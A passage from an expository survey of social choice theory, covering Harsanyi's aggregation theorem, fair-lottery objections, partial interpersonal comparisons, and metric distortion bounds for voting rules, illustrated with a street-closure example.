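Ann and Ben have the same preferences in every row, including the same attitudes to risk. Nash welfare is the only rule unaffected by a change of units, while only the sum is unaffected by a change of zero point.

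Anyone who applies these criteria must therefore choose a scale. Ge and colleagues represent each person by a list of preference weights and scale every list to the same magnitude, which in effect assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. Under that assumption, an option's average utility can be learned from one comparison per person, but its spread cannot.

### Harsanyi's theorem

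The economist John Harsanyi published an influential argument for the sum in 1955. It concerns lotteries over outcomes, and its premises, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) set them out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, are these:

1. Every person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Such a person can compare any two lotteries, ranks them transitively and never changes preference abruptly when probabilities change slightly. The person also satisfies an independence condition: replacing one part of a lottery with something better, and leaving the rest alone, makes the whole lottery better.
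2. Society ranks lotteries by expected utility too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. These premises allow negative weights unless the third is replaced by Pareto preference, which says that if every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. Equal weights also require the premise that society treats people alike, and a common scale on which to apply it. The weights may not be unique. For example, if two people have identical preferences, only their combined weight matters.

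The example with y and y′ shows how the premises work together. Suppose a fair coin decides which half of the people gets 3 and which gets 1. Before the toss, everyone has an expected utility of 2, as under y, so by Pareto indifference society is indifferent between the toss and y. If society treats the two halves alike, it finds both results of the toss equally good. A society that ranks lotteries by expected utility must then value the toss as much as either result. So y′ is as good as y, and preferring the more equal option contradicts at least one premise.

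Someone who still prefers y can question what the numbers mean. In this theorem, giving an outcome a utility of 2 means only that the person would accept it in exchange for an even chance of outcomes with utilities of 3 and 1. A cautious person's utilities therefore reflect a dislike of risk, and critics doubt that adding them to other people's measures how well everyone's lives go in total.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Danan and colleagues report from earlier work that the same kind of premises lead to an impossibility when people have different beliefs. Unanimity is also less persuasive in that case. A resident may support a trial closure because she is certain it will become permanent, and a shopkeeper because he is certain it will fail and end the debate. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason for the trial. Pivato and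 Tchouante-Ngamo (2022) avoid the impossibility with a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only to gambles whose probabilities people nearly agree on despite their different beliefs. They still obtain a weighted sum of utilities, and society's beliefs need not be related to its members' beliefs in any particular way.

### Fair chances and fair results

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's argument ignores whether people have a fair chance. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally good claims to one parking space, which they cannot share. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. The independence condition then implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving Ann the space outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

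The disagreement extends beyond ties. Suppose the space is worth 1.01 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The expected total is 1.01 if Ann gets it and 1.005 if they toss a coin, so a utilitarian council must give it to Ann. Someone who shares Diamond's view would still toss the coin and accept the expected loss of 0.005. That person can keep Pareto indifference but must reject the premise that society ranks lotteries by expected utility.

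Some defenders of the theorem reply that a toss is useful because it prevents favouritism and resentment, and people's utilities can already include these effects. This explains many real lotteries, but it does not answer someone who thinks the toss is fairer even without these effects.

Another reply is that unfairness is part of the outcome. If Ben never had a chance, he has suffered a wrong that he would not have suffered by losing a toss, so "Ann gets the space by decree" and "Ann gets the space by lot" are different outcomes. Preferring the toss is then consistent with independence, because the toss no longer mixes the same outcomes that the council could choose directly. But if any detail of the procedure can make two outcomes different, the independence condition rules out very little.

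Another objection concerns consistency over time. Suppose the coin has come up for Ben. The council preferred a toss to giving Ben the space outright, so it seems to have the same reason to toss again, and so on forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ann has already had her chance. This is reasonable, but it makes the right decision depend on the chances people had in the past as well as on what can still happen.

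The toss gives people fair chances but not a fair result, since someone always ends up without a space. To separate the two, suppose the council could also toss a coin to decide whether to build two spaces or none.

| Plan | Heads: Ann, Ben | Tails: Ann, Ben | Expected utility: Ann, Ben | Expected total | Expected utility of whoever ends up worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the space | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
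| Toss for one space | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Toss for two spaces or none | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |

A council that cares about equal chances prefers both tosses to the first plan. One that cares about equal results prefers the third plan to the second. Ann and Ben are each indifferent between those two plans, so this council must reject Pareto indifference. A utilitarian council finds all three plans equally good. *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) describes indifference to both kinds of equality as characteristic of Harsanyi-style utilitarianism.

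Ensuring equal results can require giving someone worse chances even when this benefits nobody else. Suppose Ann gets 1 on heads and 3 on tails whatever the council does. Ben can either get the same as Ann, or get 4 on heads and 2 on tails. An even chance of 4 or 2 is clearly better for Ben than an even chance of 1 or 3, but it guarantees that he and Ann end up unequal. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) discusses a similar case in which the other person may never exist. The paper's principle favours the better chances, while an egalitarian might accept worse ones to ensure equality.

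### Comparisons within a range

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and the rescaling table shows how much can depend on them. But a council usually has some idea how people's gains and losses compare. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observes that earlier writers mostly assumed either full comparability or none, while everyday judgements often need something in between. Sen proposes allowing a range of weights and ranking one option above another only if it scores higher for every weight in the range.

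For example, suppose a resident and a driver have these utilities for the three street policies.

| | Closure | One-way | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If one unit for the driver counts as w units for the resident, the totals are 6 for closure, 4 + 3w for one-way and 4w for no change. The council's ranking depends on how precisely it knows w.

| What the council knows about w | One-way or closure | One-way or no change | Closure or no change |
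|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Between ½ and 2 | undecided | one-way | undecided |
| Between ¾ and 4/3 | one-way | one-way | closure |
| Exactly 1 | one-way | one-way | closure |

Without comparing the two people's gains and losses, the council cannot rank any pair of options, since the two people have opposite preferences. If w is between ½ and 2, the council can reject the no-change option, because one-way leads it by 4 − w, which is at least 2. It cannot yet rank one-way against closure, because one-way's lead is 3w − 2, which is negative at w = ½ and positive at w = 2. Narrowing the range to between ¾ and 4/3 lets the council rank every pair, even though it still doesn't know exactly how the two people's gains and losses compare.

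Narrowing the range can add comparisons but never reverses one, and the comparisons never form a cycle. Sen's approach therefore degrades gradually as information gets worse. In Blackorby's variant (*Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, 1975), a person's weight depends on the options, so people who feel more strongly about a pair have more say over it.

The method becomes very cautious when many people are involved. Suppose each of the ten street users has a weight that could be anywhere between ½ and 2, independently of the others. A change is then certain to be an improvement only if the unweighted gains are more than four times the unweighted losses, because every winner's weight might be ½ and every loser's might be 2.

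Danan and colleagues connect this approach to Harsanyi's theorem. If individuals can compare all lotteries but society cannot, and the Pareto preference condition holds, society's ranking corresponds to a set of weighted sums. As with Sen's range of weights, one lottery ranks above another only when it scores higher on every sum in the set.

The theorem also covers people who cannot compare some options. It describes such a person by a set of utility functions, and the person prefers one lottery to another only if all the functions agree. Subject to a technical condition, society's utility functions are still weighted sums, each using one function from every person's set. Suppose a resident's functions rate closure anywhere from one point worse than one-way to two points better, while a driver finds closure three points worse. With equal weights, closure is between one and four points worse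 overall, so one-way is better despite the resident's indecision. If the driver found closure only one point worse, either option could be better overall.

Society can avoid this gap by selecting one function for each person, and under the theorem, society's ranking can be complete even if no individual's is. But the selection then settles the question for the resident. A person's weight can also depend on which function society uses. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the second person has a weight of ¼ with one function and ¾ with the other, and no weights independent of the functions give the same ranking.

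### Comparing gains from different starting points

Sen's range applies to whole people, as if all of a resident's gains counted more, or all counted less, than a driver's. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, Pivato (2011) starts from particular changes in someone's situation, such as a rise in income or a recovery from illness, and assumes only that some pairs of changes are comparable. One policy then ranks above another if its total gain is larger under every utility function compatible with those comparisons.

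Pivato's tax example shows how such rough comparisons can be enough to judge a transfer. Sue has $2,047 and Juan has $128. A tax takes $1,023 from Sue, but inefficiency wastes $638 of it, so Juan receives only $385. Suppose the benefit of money is roughly logarithmic for everyone, so that each doubling is worth about the same. Juan gains slightly more than two doublings, while Sue loses slightly less than one. If the council's comparison between the two people could be wrong by a factor of up to two in either direction, the transfer is still an improvement. If it could be wrong by a factor of three, the council could not tell whether the transfer is an improvement.

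The logarithmic assumption matters as much as the factor of two. If the benefit of money were proportional to the amount, Juan would gain far less than Sue lost.

Pivato also shows that such verdicts can be reached without accepting utilitarianism. The argument considers all rankings of social changes that are consistent, ignore people's identities and favour one change over another when the first is at least as good for each person. Under certain conditions, these rankings all agree on exactly the comparisons obtained by adding up gains under every compatible utility function. The main condition, which Pivato calls empathy, is that for any change one person could undergo, every other person could undergo an exactly equivalent one. Pivato concedes that this is somewhat restrictive. For example, someone in excellent health may have no possible improvement equivalent to recovering from a serious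 illness.

### When errors average out

Requiring agreement under every possible weight protects against the case in which the council has underestimated every loser's weight and overestimated every winner's. With thousands of people, this would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2013) distinguishes the case in which some comparisons do not exist from the case in which they exist but the planner does not know them. Its axioms lead to a utilitarian criterion in both cases, but only in the second can the planner treat the true comparison as a random quantity.

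Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, calculates how many people are needed. Each person has an unknown scale factor, which converts that person's utilities into common units and averages 1. The council also observes each utility with a random error that averages zero. All scale factors and all errors are independent across people. The council ignores the scale factors, averages the utilities it observes and picks the option with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − p, this option's true average is within δ of the best possible one if the number of people is at least

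8(M²C + E) / (pδ²),

where C is the largest variance of the scale factors, E is the largest variance of the errors, and M² is a limit on the average squared utility for any option. The proof is short. Each person's mistake averages zero, so the variance of the mistake in an option's average shrinks in proportion to the number of people. If the wrong option wins by enough to matter, the council must have misjudged either that option or the best one by more than δ/2, and a standard inequality bounds the probability of each error.

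In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, C is 1 and E is 5. To come within 0.2 of the best average with 99% probability, the formula requires 600,000 people. The proof works without changes for two options. With more options, the winner is likely to be one whose average the council has overestimated, so the bound has to cover errors in every option's average. Ten options would then require three million people, five times as many. But the inequality is crude. If the averages follow a normal distribution, as they nearly do in large populations, the same argument for two options requires only about 24,000 people.

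Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose 60% of people lose one point from closure and 40% gain one, but those who gain feel twice as strongly. The recorded average change is −0.2, while the true one is +0.2. As with the absent drivers, a larger survey doesn't help. If the mistakes of any two people in Pivato's example had even a correlation of 0.01, the typical error in an option's average would stay above 0.5 however many people took part, well over the tolerance of 0.2.

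People can also exaggerate their utilities. Rescaling everyone's answers to the same range limits this. Pivato shows that the large-population result still holds after rescaling if people answer honestly and the strength of their preferences varies independently. But a strategic voter would give every option either the lowest or the highest score, which turns the method into approval voting.

Even approval ballots or rankings can be enough under stronger assumptions. Suppose each person's utilities are random draws from one symmetric distribution, arranged to match that person's ranking, and people with different rankings feel equally strongly on average. With three options, the Borda rule then almost certainly comes close to the highest total utility in a large population. With more options, the best scores for each rank depend on the distribution. For seven options and a normal distribution,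 they are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1, with wider gaps at the top and bottom instead of Borda's equal gaps.

Majority comparisons can also find the option with the highest total utility, and *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) describes distributions of utility across the population for which they do. For any two options, each person's utility difference is their utility for the first minus their utility for the second. The first option has the higher total if the mean difference is positive, and it wins a majority vote if the median difference is positive. If the mean and median have the same sign for every pair, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility.

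Case B of the street example violates this condition. Closure is worth nine points more than one-way to each of the four residents, one point less to each shopkeeper and two points less to each driver. The mean difference is +2.7 and the median is −1, so the majority chooses one-way even though the average utility of closure is more than twice that of one-way.

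## What is lost when only rankings are known

In the street example, the same ten rankings fit both case A, where one-way has the highest average utility, and case B, where closure does. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because rankings don't distinguish such cases.

Utilities are consistent with a profile of rankings if nobody ranks an option above one that they value more. The distortion of an outcome is the largest ratio, over all consistent utilities, of the highest social welfare that any option offers to the social welfare of the outcome. If the outcome is a lottery, its expected welfare is used. The distortion of a rule is the largest distortion of its outcomes over all profiles. A rule with distortion 1 would always select the best option. In case B, the ratio for one-way is 4.6/1.9, so the distortion of one-way on these ten rankings is at least 2.4.

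The definition of distortion assumes honest rankings and unlimited computing time, so only the missing information can cause the loss. A lower bound on distortion therefore applies to every rule that uses only rankings.

### Utilities without a common scale

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. If utilities can be any non-negative numbers, a rule that picks a single winner from rankings alone cannot guarantee any limit on distortion. When two people disagree about two options, the person who wanted the rejected option may care more than the other person by any factor.

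A lottery that ignores the ballots and gives each of m options an equal chance yields, on average, at least 1/m of the highest possible welfare, so its distortion is at most m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that no rule has distortion of a lower order than m. If m people each have a different favourite, any rule must give some favourite a probability of at most 1/m, and the person who wants it may be the only one who cares about the decision.

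Researchers therefore usually normalise utilities so that each person's add up to 1. This is a strong assumption because it gives everyone the same total weight, but it makes rankings informative. The best distortion without a lottery is then of order m². To see why, suppose ten people rank eleven options, and each has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. If the rule selects the shared second choice, its total utility may be zero, because people may care only about their favourites. If the rule selects one person's favourite, that person may value each option at 1/11, while the other nine divide their utility evenly between their own favourite and the shared option. The selected option then has a total utility of 1/11 and the shared option about 4.6, which is about 50 times as much. Plurality never does worse than m², because its winner has at least 1/m of the first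 places and each of those voters values it at 1/m or more.

The best distortion a lottery rule can guarantee is of order √m. Craig Boutilier and co-authors proved in 2012 that no lottery rule can improve on this order, and Ebadian and colleagues give a similar proof for utilities that are all 0 or 1. Suppose 100 people form ten groups of ten. Each person has a different favourite, and the members of each group share a second choice. Any lottery must give at least one of the ten shared options a probability of at most 1/10. The members of that group may like their shared option as much as their favourites, while everyone else likes only their own favourite. The shared option then pleases ten people and every other option pleases one. The lottery pleases at most 1.9 people on average, so its distortion is at least 5.26.

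Ebadian and colleagues also found a rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 2√m, which closed the remaining gap up to a constant factor. If the rule must also ensure that nobody can gain in expectation by misreporting, the best possible distortion is only slightly worse, of order √(m log m). The harmonic rule, which achieves this, spreads half its probability evenly over the options and assigns the other half in proportion to points, with 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on.

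### Costs as distances

In 2015, Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proposed a different assumption. In their metric model, voters and options are points in a space, and the rule has no access to the distances between them. An option's distance from a person measures how bad it is for that person, so people rank options from nearest to farthest. The distances need not be geographical; they only have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion becomes the average distance to the outcome divided by the lowest average distance to any option, again in the worst case.

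This assumption rules out the examples in which only one person cares about the decision. If someone is indifferent between two options, their distance from each is at least half the distance between the options. Indifferent people therefore add to the total distance for the best option too, which limits the ratio.

The smallest interesting case has two voters who disagree about options a and b. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) describes the two arrangements that matter. Suppose a and b are 4 units apart. In the first arrangement, the voter who prefers a stands at a and the other stands halfway between the options, so the voters' average distance is 1 from a and 3 from b. In the second, the voter who prefers b stands at b and the other stands halfway, so the averages are reversed. The rankings are the same in both, so a rule that always picks one option can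 choose the one whose average distance is 3 times the optimum. A fair coin gives an expected average distance of 2 in both arrangements, or twice the optimum, and a biased coin does worse in one of them. Therefore no rule can guarantee a factor below 3 without a lottery, or below 2 with one.

If a share s of voters prefer a to b, the average distance from voters to a is at most 2/s − 1 times their average distance to b. To see why, let D be the distance between a and b. Each voter who prefers a is at least D/2 from b, so the average distance to b is at least sD/2. The other voters are at most D farther from a than from b, so the average distance to a exceeds the average distance to b by at most (1 − s)D. These two bounds together give the factor 2/s − 1. This factor is at most 3 when s is at least 1/2, so an option that wins or ties every majority comparison has a distortion of at most 3.

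On the street, 60% prefer one-way to closure and 70% prefer it to no change, so the distortion of one-way is at most 2/0.6 − 1, or 2.33. Only 40% prefer closure to one-way, and the distortion of closure is 4. This happens if the four residents are halfway between closure and one-way, and the other six people and the no-change option are at the same point as one-way.

### Plurality Veto

When majorities cycle, every option loses a comparison and the argument above no longer gives a distortion of 3. The Copeland rule, which selects the option with the most pairwise wins, has a distortion of 5. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a rule can always achieve 3 without using a lottery. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe then found a much simpler rule, Plurality Veto, which Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal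 Metric Distortion*.

Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Each voter in turn then removes one point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The option that loses its last point on the final turn wins. The table shows the count for the street, with the residents going first.

| Voters | Remove points from | Closure | One-way | No change |
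|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Three residents | no change | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth resident | one-way | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three shopkeepers | closure | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First driver | closure | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other two drivers | one-way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-way wins. The fourth resident would rather have removed a point from no change, but it had none left.

The proof that this rule attains a distortion of 3 pairs up voters. Each point comes from one voter's first choice and is removed on one voter's turn, so we can pair each voter v with the voter u whose point v removed. (A voter may be their own partner.) The eventual winner still had a point at that moment, so v likes the winner at least as much as u's first choice, and the winner is at least as close to v. For any other option o, the distance from v to u's first choice is at most the sum of the distances from v to o, from o to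 u, and from u to u's first choice. The last of these is at most the distance from u to o, since u's first choice is at least as close to u as o is. The distance from v to the winner is therefore at most the distance from v to o plus twice the distance from u to o. Everyone is a partner exactly once, so summing over all voters shows that the winner's total distance is at most three times that of o. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, note that the analysis of all known rules with optimal distortion relies on such a pairing.

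The winner can depend on the order of turns, which violates anonymity. In the three-person cycle, each person removes the only point of their own last choice, so the winner is the last choice of whoever goes last. Kizilkaya and Kempe's later version avoids this by having everyone remove points simultaneously at a steady rate.

### Lotteries from a two-player game

Maximal lotteries treat all voters and options alike, even when majorities cycle. They are defined by a game in which two players each name an option, possibly at random, and a randomly drawn voter decides which of the two wins. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of this game, meaning that a player who uses it wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. If one option beats all the others in majority comparisons, the lottery selects it with certainty.

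In the three-person cycle, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of 1/3. Suppose the opponent names closure. The lottery is equally likely to draw closure, which ties; one-way, which loses to closure with probability 2/3; or no change, which loses with probability 1/3. If a tie counts as half a win, closure wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time. By symmetry, the other two policies do no better.

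When the majorities differ in size, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Minneapolis council election, Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Among these three candidates, the maximal lottery elects Worlobah with probability 225/313, or 72%, Arab with 23% and Gordon with 5%. Gordon's probability is the smallest because Worlobah and Arab were nearly tied. If Worlobah had led Arab by much more, the lottery would elect Gordon, who beats Worlobah, more often.

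Stable lotteries are defined using a variant of the game in which one player draws k options independently from a lottery and the opponent names one. A random voter then picks a favourite from all k + 1, and the first player wins if it is one of the k draws. In a stable k-lottery, no option the opponent names wins with probability above 1/(k+1). To see why such a lottery exists, suppose the first player knew the opponent's strategy and copied it. All k + 1 options would then come from the same lottery, so the opponent's would be the favourite with probability 1/(k+1). The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the first player can do as well without knowing the opponent's strategy.

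With k = 1, a stable lottery is a maximal lottery. With k = 2, the stable lottery for the street selects one-way with probability 80% and closure with 20%. If the opponent names "no change", the three shopkeepers always prefer it, and the drivers prefer it only if both draws are closure, which happens 4% of the time. The opponent therefore wins with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.312, just below the limit of 1/3. As k grows, first choices matter more and the lottery approaches picking a random voter's favourite.

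Stable lotteries also explain the 2√m guarantee for normalised utilities. Ebadian and colleagues use a closely related lottery over committees of √m options. For any option a, the expected number of people who prefer a to the whole committee is below n/√m, where n is the number of voters. Everyone else likes some committee member at least as much as a. Since nobody's utility for an option exceeds 1, the total welfare of the committee's members is on average at least the welfare of a minus n/√m. Drawing one member at random yields 1/√m of the committee's total on average. The rule draws from the committee half the time and otherwise draws from all m options with equal probability, which yields at least n/m on average. The two terms in n cancel, so the rule's expected welfare is at least 1/(2√m) of the welfare of a.

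### How close lotteries come to the limit

In the metric model, drawing one of n voters at random and choosing that person's favourite has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, and a maximal lottery has a distortion of 3. Neither improves on Plurality Veto by an amount that stays fixed as n grows, but these two methods have different worst cases.

A maximal lottery does badly when a bare majority stands halfway between two options but ranks the first higher, and everyone else is exactly at the second. It selects the first option, whose total distance from the voters is three times that of the second. Choosing a random voter's favourite would only double the total distance in expectation. Choosing a voter's favourite does badly when almost everyone has a different favourite that is far from everyone else, and a good compromise is nobody's first choice.

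Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu used this difference in 2024 to prove a bound of 2.753, the first below 3 by a fixed amount. Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, 2026) and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5 by tossing a coin to choose between a maximal lottery and a version of the veto rule. In that version, all voters remove points from the options simultaneously, and each option's probability of winning is proportional to its average number of points during the process. Frank shows that 2.5 is exact for this mixture, using an example in which a favourite's total distance from the voters is on average nearly three times the minimum, and the maximal lottery selects a second compromise whose total distance is nearly twice the minimum.

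Progress then came from abandoning mixtures. Even a plain stable 2-lottery attains 7/3, about 2.33. Shah obtained 2.1441 by letting the number of draws in a stable lottery be random. In September 2026, Cai, Frank and colleagues proved that a more general family attains 2.1248. This family replaces the chance of beating k draws with any increasing function of how highly a voter ranks an option relative to the lottery, and they searched for the best function. The main ideas of their analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

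The best lower bound, 2.11264, dates from 2022 and disproved a conjecture that lotteries could attain 2. Seddighin and Seddighin list the same lower and upper bounds in November 2026, so the gap is about 0.012. Closing it would have little practical effect, because any lottery based only on rankings can have slightly more than twice the optimal cost in some cases, and known rules do almost as well as that limit allows.

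Less detailed information leads to higher distortion. The table combines results that Lin and Wang (2026) prove or collect in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*. A range means the exact value is still unknown.

| What the rule knows | Best distortion without a lottery | Best distortion with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Which option wins each majority comparison | at most 5 | 4 |
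| The share of voters on each side of each comparison | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| The share of voters with each ranking of any three options | 3 to 3.8284 | 7/3 |
| Everyone's full ranking | 3 | 2.11264 to 2.1248 |

Knowing the margins of victory improves a lottery's result by a full point, while going from rankings of three options to full rankings gains at most 0.23. A council with thousands of participants could therefore ask each to rank three randomly chosen options and lose little, provided the sample is large enough to estimate the shares.

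A lottery is harder to explain than a count, and it may draw an option that most people reject. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It shows that every option a maximal lottery can draw has a distortion below 8.124, so even an unlucky draw is not arbitrarily bad. It also shows that one can publish a short list, draw from it with equal chances, and still guarantee a distortion below 3. Seddighin and Seddighin reduce the list to two options with unequal chances, but the improvement they guarantee in general is extremely small. If the distortion is 3 − ε, one has to take logarithms more than 4,000 times in succession, starting from 1/ε, to get down to 1. Their guarantee is useful when one option is popular, for example 7/3 if half the voters rank it first. No rule limited to two options can guarantee less than 7/3 in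 general.

### When a low average hides someone badly served

Suppose 99 of 100 people rank plan a above plan b, and one ranks b above a. Any sensible rule selects a, and people's average distance from a is at most 1.02 times their average distance from b. But the dissenter might be 3 units from a and 1 unit from b, while everyone else is 1 unit from both. Choosing a then leaves the worst-off person three times as far from the selected plan as choosing b would.

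Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, prove that an outcome with distortion D has a fairness ratio below D + 2. To define the fairness ratio, they add up the k largest individual costs under the selected option, for every k from 1 to n, and divide by the smallest such sum that any option allows. The ratio for k = n compares total costs, and the ratio for k = 1 compares the costs of whoever is worst off. The fairness ratio is the highest of these values in the worst case.

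The reason is easiest to see for k = 1. Suppose the worst-off person is at distance f from the selected option, while nobody is farther than g from some option o. By the triangle inequality, f is at most the sum of three distances: from the selected option to any other person, from that person to o, and from o to the worst-off person. The last two are at most g each, so everyone is at least f − 2g from the selected option. The average distance to the selected option is therefore at least f − 2g, while the average distance to o is at most g. The ratio of these averages is at least f/g − 2 and cannot exceed D, so f/g is at most D + 2. If one person is extremely far from the selected option while everyone else is close to it, every other option must also leave someone far away.

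As Cai, Frank and colleagues note, the same bound applies to every monotone symmetric norm of the costs. These norms measure overall size, ignore people's identities and never fall when someone's cost rises. They include the total, the largest cost and the root mean square. Plurality Veto is therefore within a factor of 5 of the optimum for all these measures simultaneously, even though a different option may be best for each. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala had shown in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) that Copeland also has a fairness ratio of at most 5. Averaging the inequality over the draws of a lottery bounds the expected cost of whoever ends up worst off. For the lottery with distortion 2.1248, this expected cost is at most 4.1248 times the lowest possible.

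Other common rules do much worse as the number of options, m, increases. Goel and colleagues find that the fairness ratios of plurality and Borda grow in proportion to m, while that of the single transferable vote grows no faster than log m. An outcome can have a fairness ratio below 3 only if every voter ranks it first.

But this notion of fairness does not guarantee a large minority any share of the outcome. Suppose 51 people are located exactly at one option and 49 exactly at another. Given these distances, the majority's option is best by every measure in the family, because it leaves fewer losers, and the losers are equally far away under either choice. A rule that selects it every year gets a perfect score, although 49% of people never get what they want.

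### Proportional fairness from rankings

Ebadian and colleagues study a measure that does protect such groups. It uses utilities instead of distances, and it applies to lotteries or to dividing a budget in the same proportions. To compare lottery x with any lottery y, each person's utility from y is divided by their utility from x, and these ratios are averaged over everyone. The score of x is the highest average that any y can achieve. The lowest possible score is 1, and when utilities are known, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare attains it. If x gives someone zero utility and another option would give that person more, the score of x is infinite.

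When only rankings are known, the worst case is that each person values everything down to some point in their ranking equally and everything below it at zero. The score of a lottery x against an option a is the average, over people, of 1 divided by the probability that x draws something the person ranks at least as high as a. The overall score of x is the highest of these averages across all options a.

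On the street, always choosing one-way has an infinite score, since the residents may care only about closure. Adopting a random person's favourite gives closure a 40% chance and the other policies 30% each. When this method is tested against one-way, the inverted probabilities are 1/0.7 for the residents, 1/0.6 for the shopkeepers and 1/0.3 for the drivers, and the average is 2.07. Testing against closure or no change gives lower averages, so the score is 2.07. Probabilities of 33% for closure, 37% for one-way and 30% for no change reduce it to 1.85, which is close to the best possible for these rankings.

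Ebadian and colleagues prove that with m options, some lottery always has a score of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), and that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth. The bound is 12.6 with 100 options and 21.8 with 10,000. Over the same range, the corresponding guarantee for average utility, 2√m, rises from 20 to 200. Proportional fairness is therefore easier to approximate from rankings than average utility, but this advantage disappears if the rule must also give nobody a reason to misreport, since the best score is then at least of order √m. Proportional fairness also doesn't require normalised utilities, because it uses only ratios between one person's utilities.

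The same guarantee carries over to Nash welfare and to the core. A division of the budget is in the core if no group making up a share s of the population could spend a share s of the budget in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. If utilities are known, such a division always exists. Now suppose only rankings are known, and two people rank option a first while a third ranks b first. If each cares only about their favourite, the core requires exactly two thirds of the budget for a and one third for b. But if the third person values all options equally, that division is not in the core, because spending everything on a would benefit the other two and harm no one. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a division in the core. The best approximation allows a group to object only if its share of the budget could give every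 member a certain multiple of their present utility, and that multiple has to grow like log m.

Proportional fairness and low metric distortion can also lead to different outcomes. In the street example, one-way is the best single choice in the metric model, while proportional fairness leads to an almost even random draw. Such a split is attractive when the council can divide a budget, but for a single decision about one street, it gives the shopkeepers a 30% chance of getting a policy that seven of the ten people consider worse than one-way.

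### How far to trust the guarantees

One objection to distortion is that it measures only the worst case. Cai, Frank and colleagues call the election behind the lower bound of 2.11264 "particular and unnatural", and real utilities may never come close to it. A rule with distortion 3, such as Plurality Veto, may do no better in ordinary elections than one with distortion 5, such as Copeland. In the street example, both select one-way. Pivato's results on large populations show that even Borda can be nearly optimal when people's utilities vary independently. A worst-case guarantee doesn't require that independence, which matters when a whole group shares the same errors. A council can also compute the worst case for the ballots it has. Boutilier and co-authors' method finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for a given set of rankings when utilities are normalised. In a three-voter example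 from Ebadian and colleagues, that distortion is only 1.54.

Another criticism of the metric model is that people's opinions are not points in a space. Cai, Frank and colleagues reply that the rule uses only the rankings, so it has to perform well in every space that fits them. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular map of opinions. But the triangle inequality still excludes some patterns of utility, and in the street example this changes the recommendation.

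| Policy | Distortion with each person's utilities adding up to 1 | Distortion with costs as distances |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 4.38 | 4 |
| One-way | 5 | 2.33 |
| No change | 6 | 3 |

With normalised utilities, closure has the lowest distortion, because the four residents may care only about closure. With distances, the one-way option has the lowest distortion and closure has the highest. The council cannot tell from the rankings which assumption is right, so it has to judge whether the residents could plausibly have far more at stake than the others. Shah reports that rules designed for one model can perform poorly in the other, but that Gkatzelis, Mohamad Latifian and Shah found rules that are near-optimal in both.

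Finally, distortion measures only the total, and it requires one person's costs to be comparable with another's. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this comparability. The D + 2 theorem partly answers the first objection because it covers the worst-off person as well as the total, but it still compares people by measuring everyone's distance in the same units. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. In case B, the average utilities of closure and one-way are 4.6 and 1.9, a ratio of 2.4. If the council instead records how far each person falls short of 10, the averages are 5.4 and 8.1, a ratio of 1.5, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash welfare, proportional fairness and the core need no common unit, but they do need a meaningful zero for each person.

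## Proportional representation of groups

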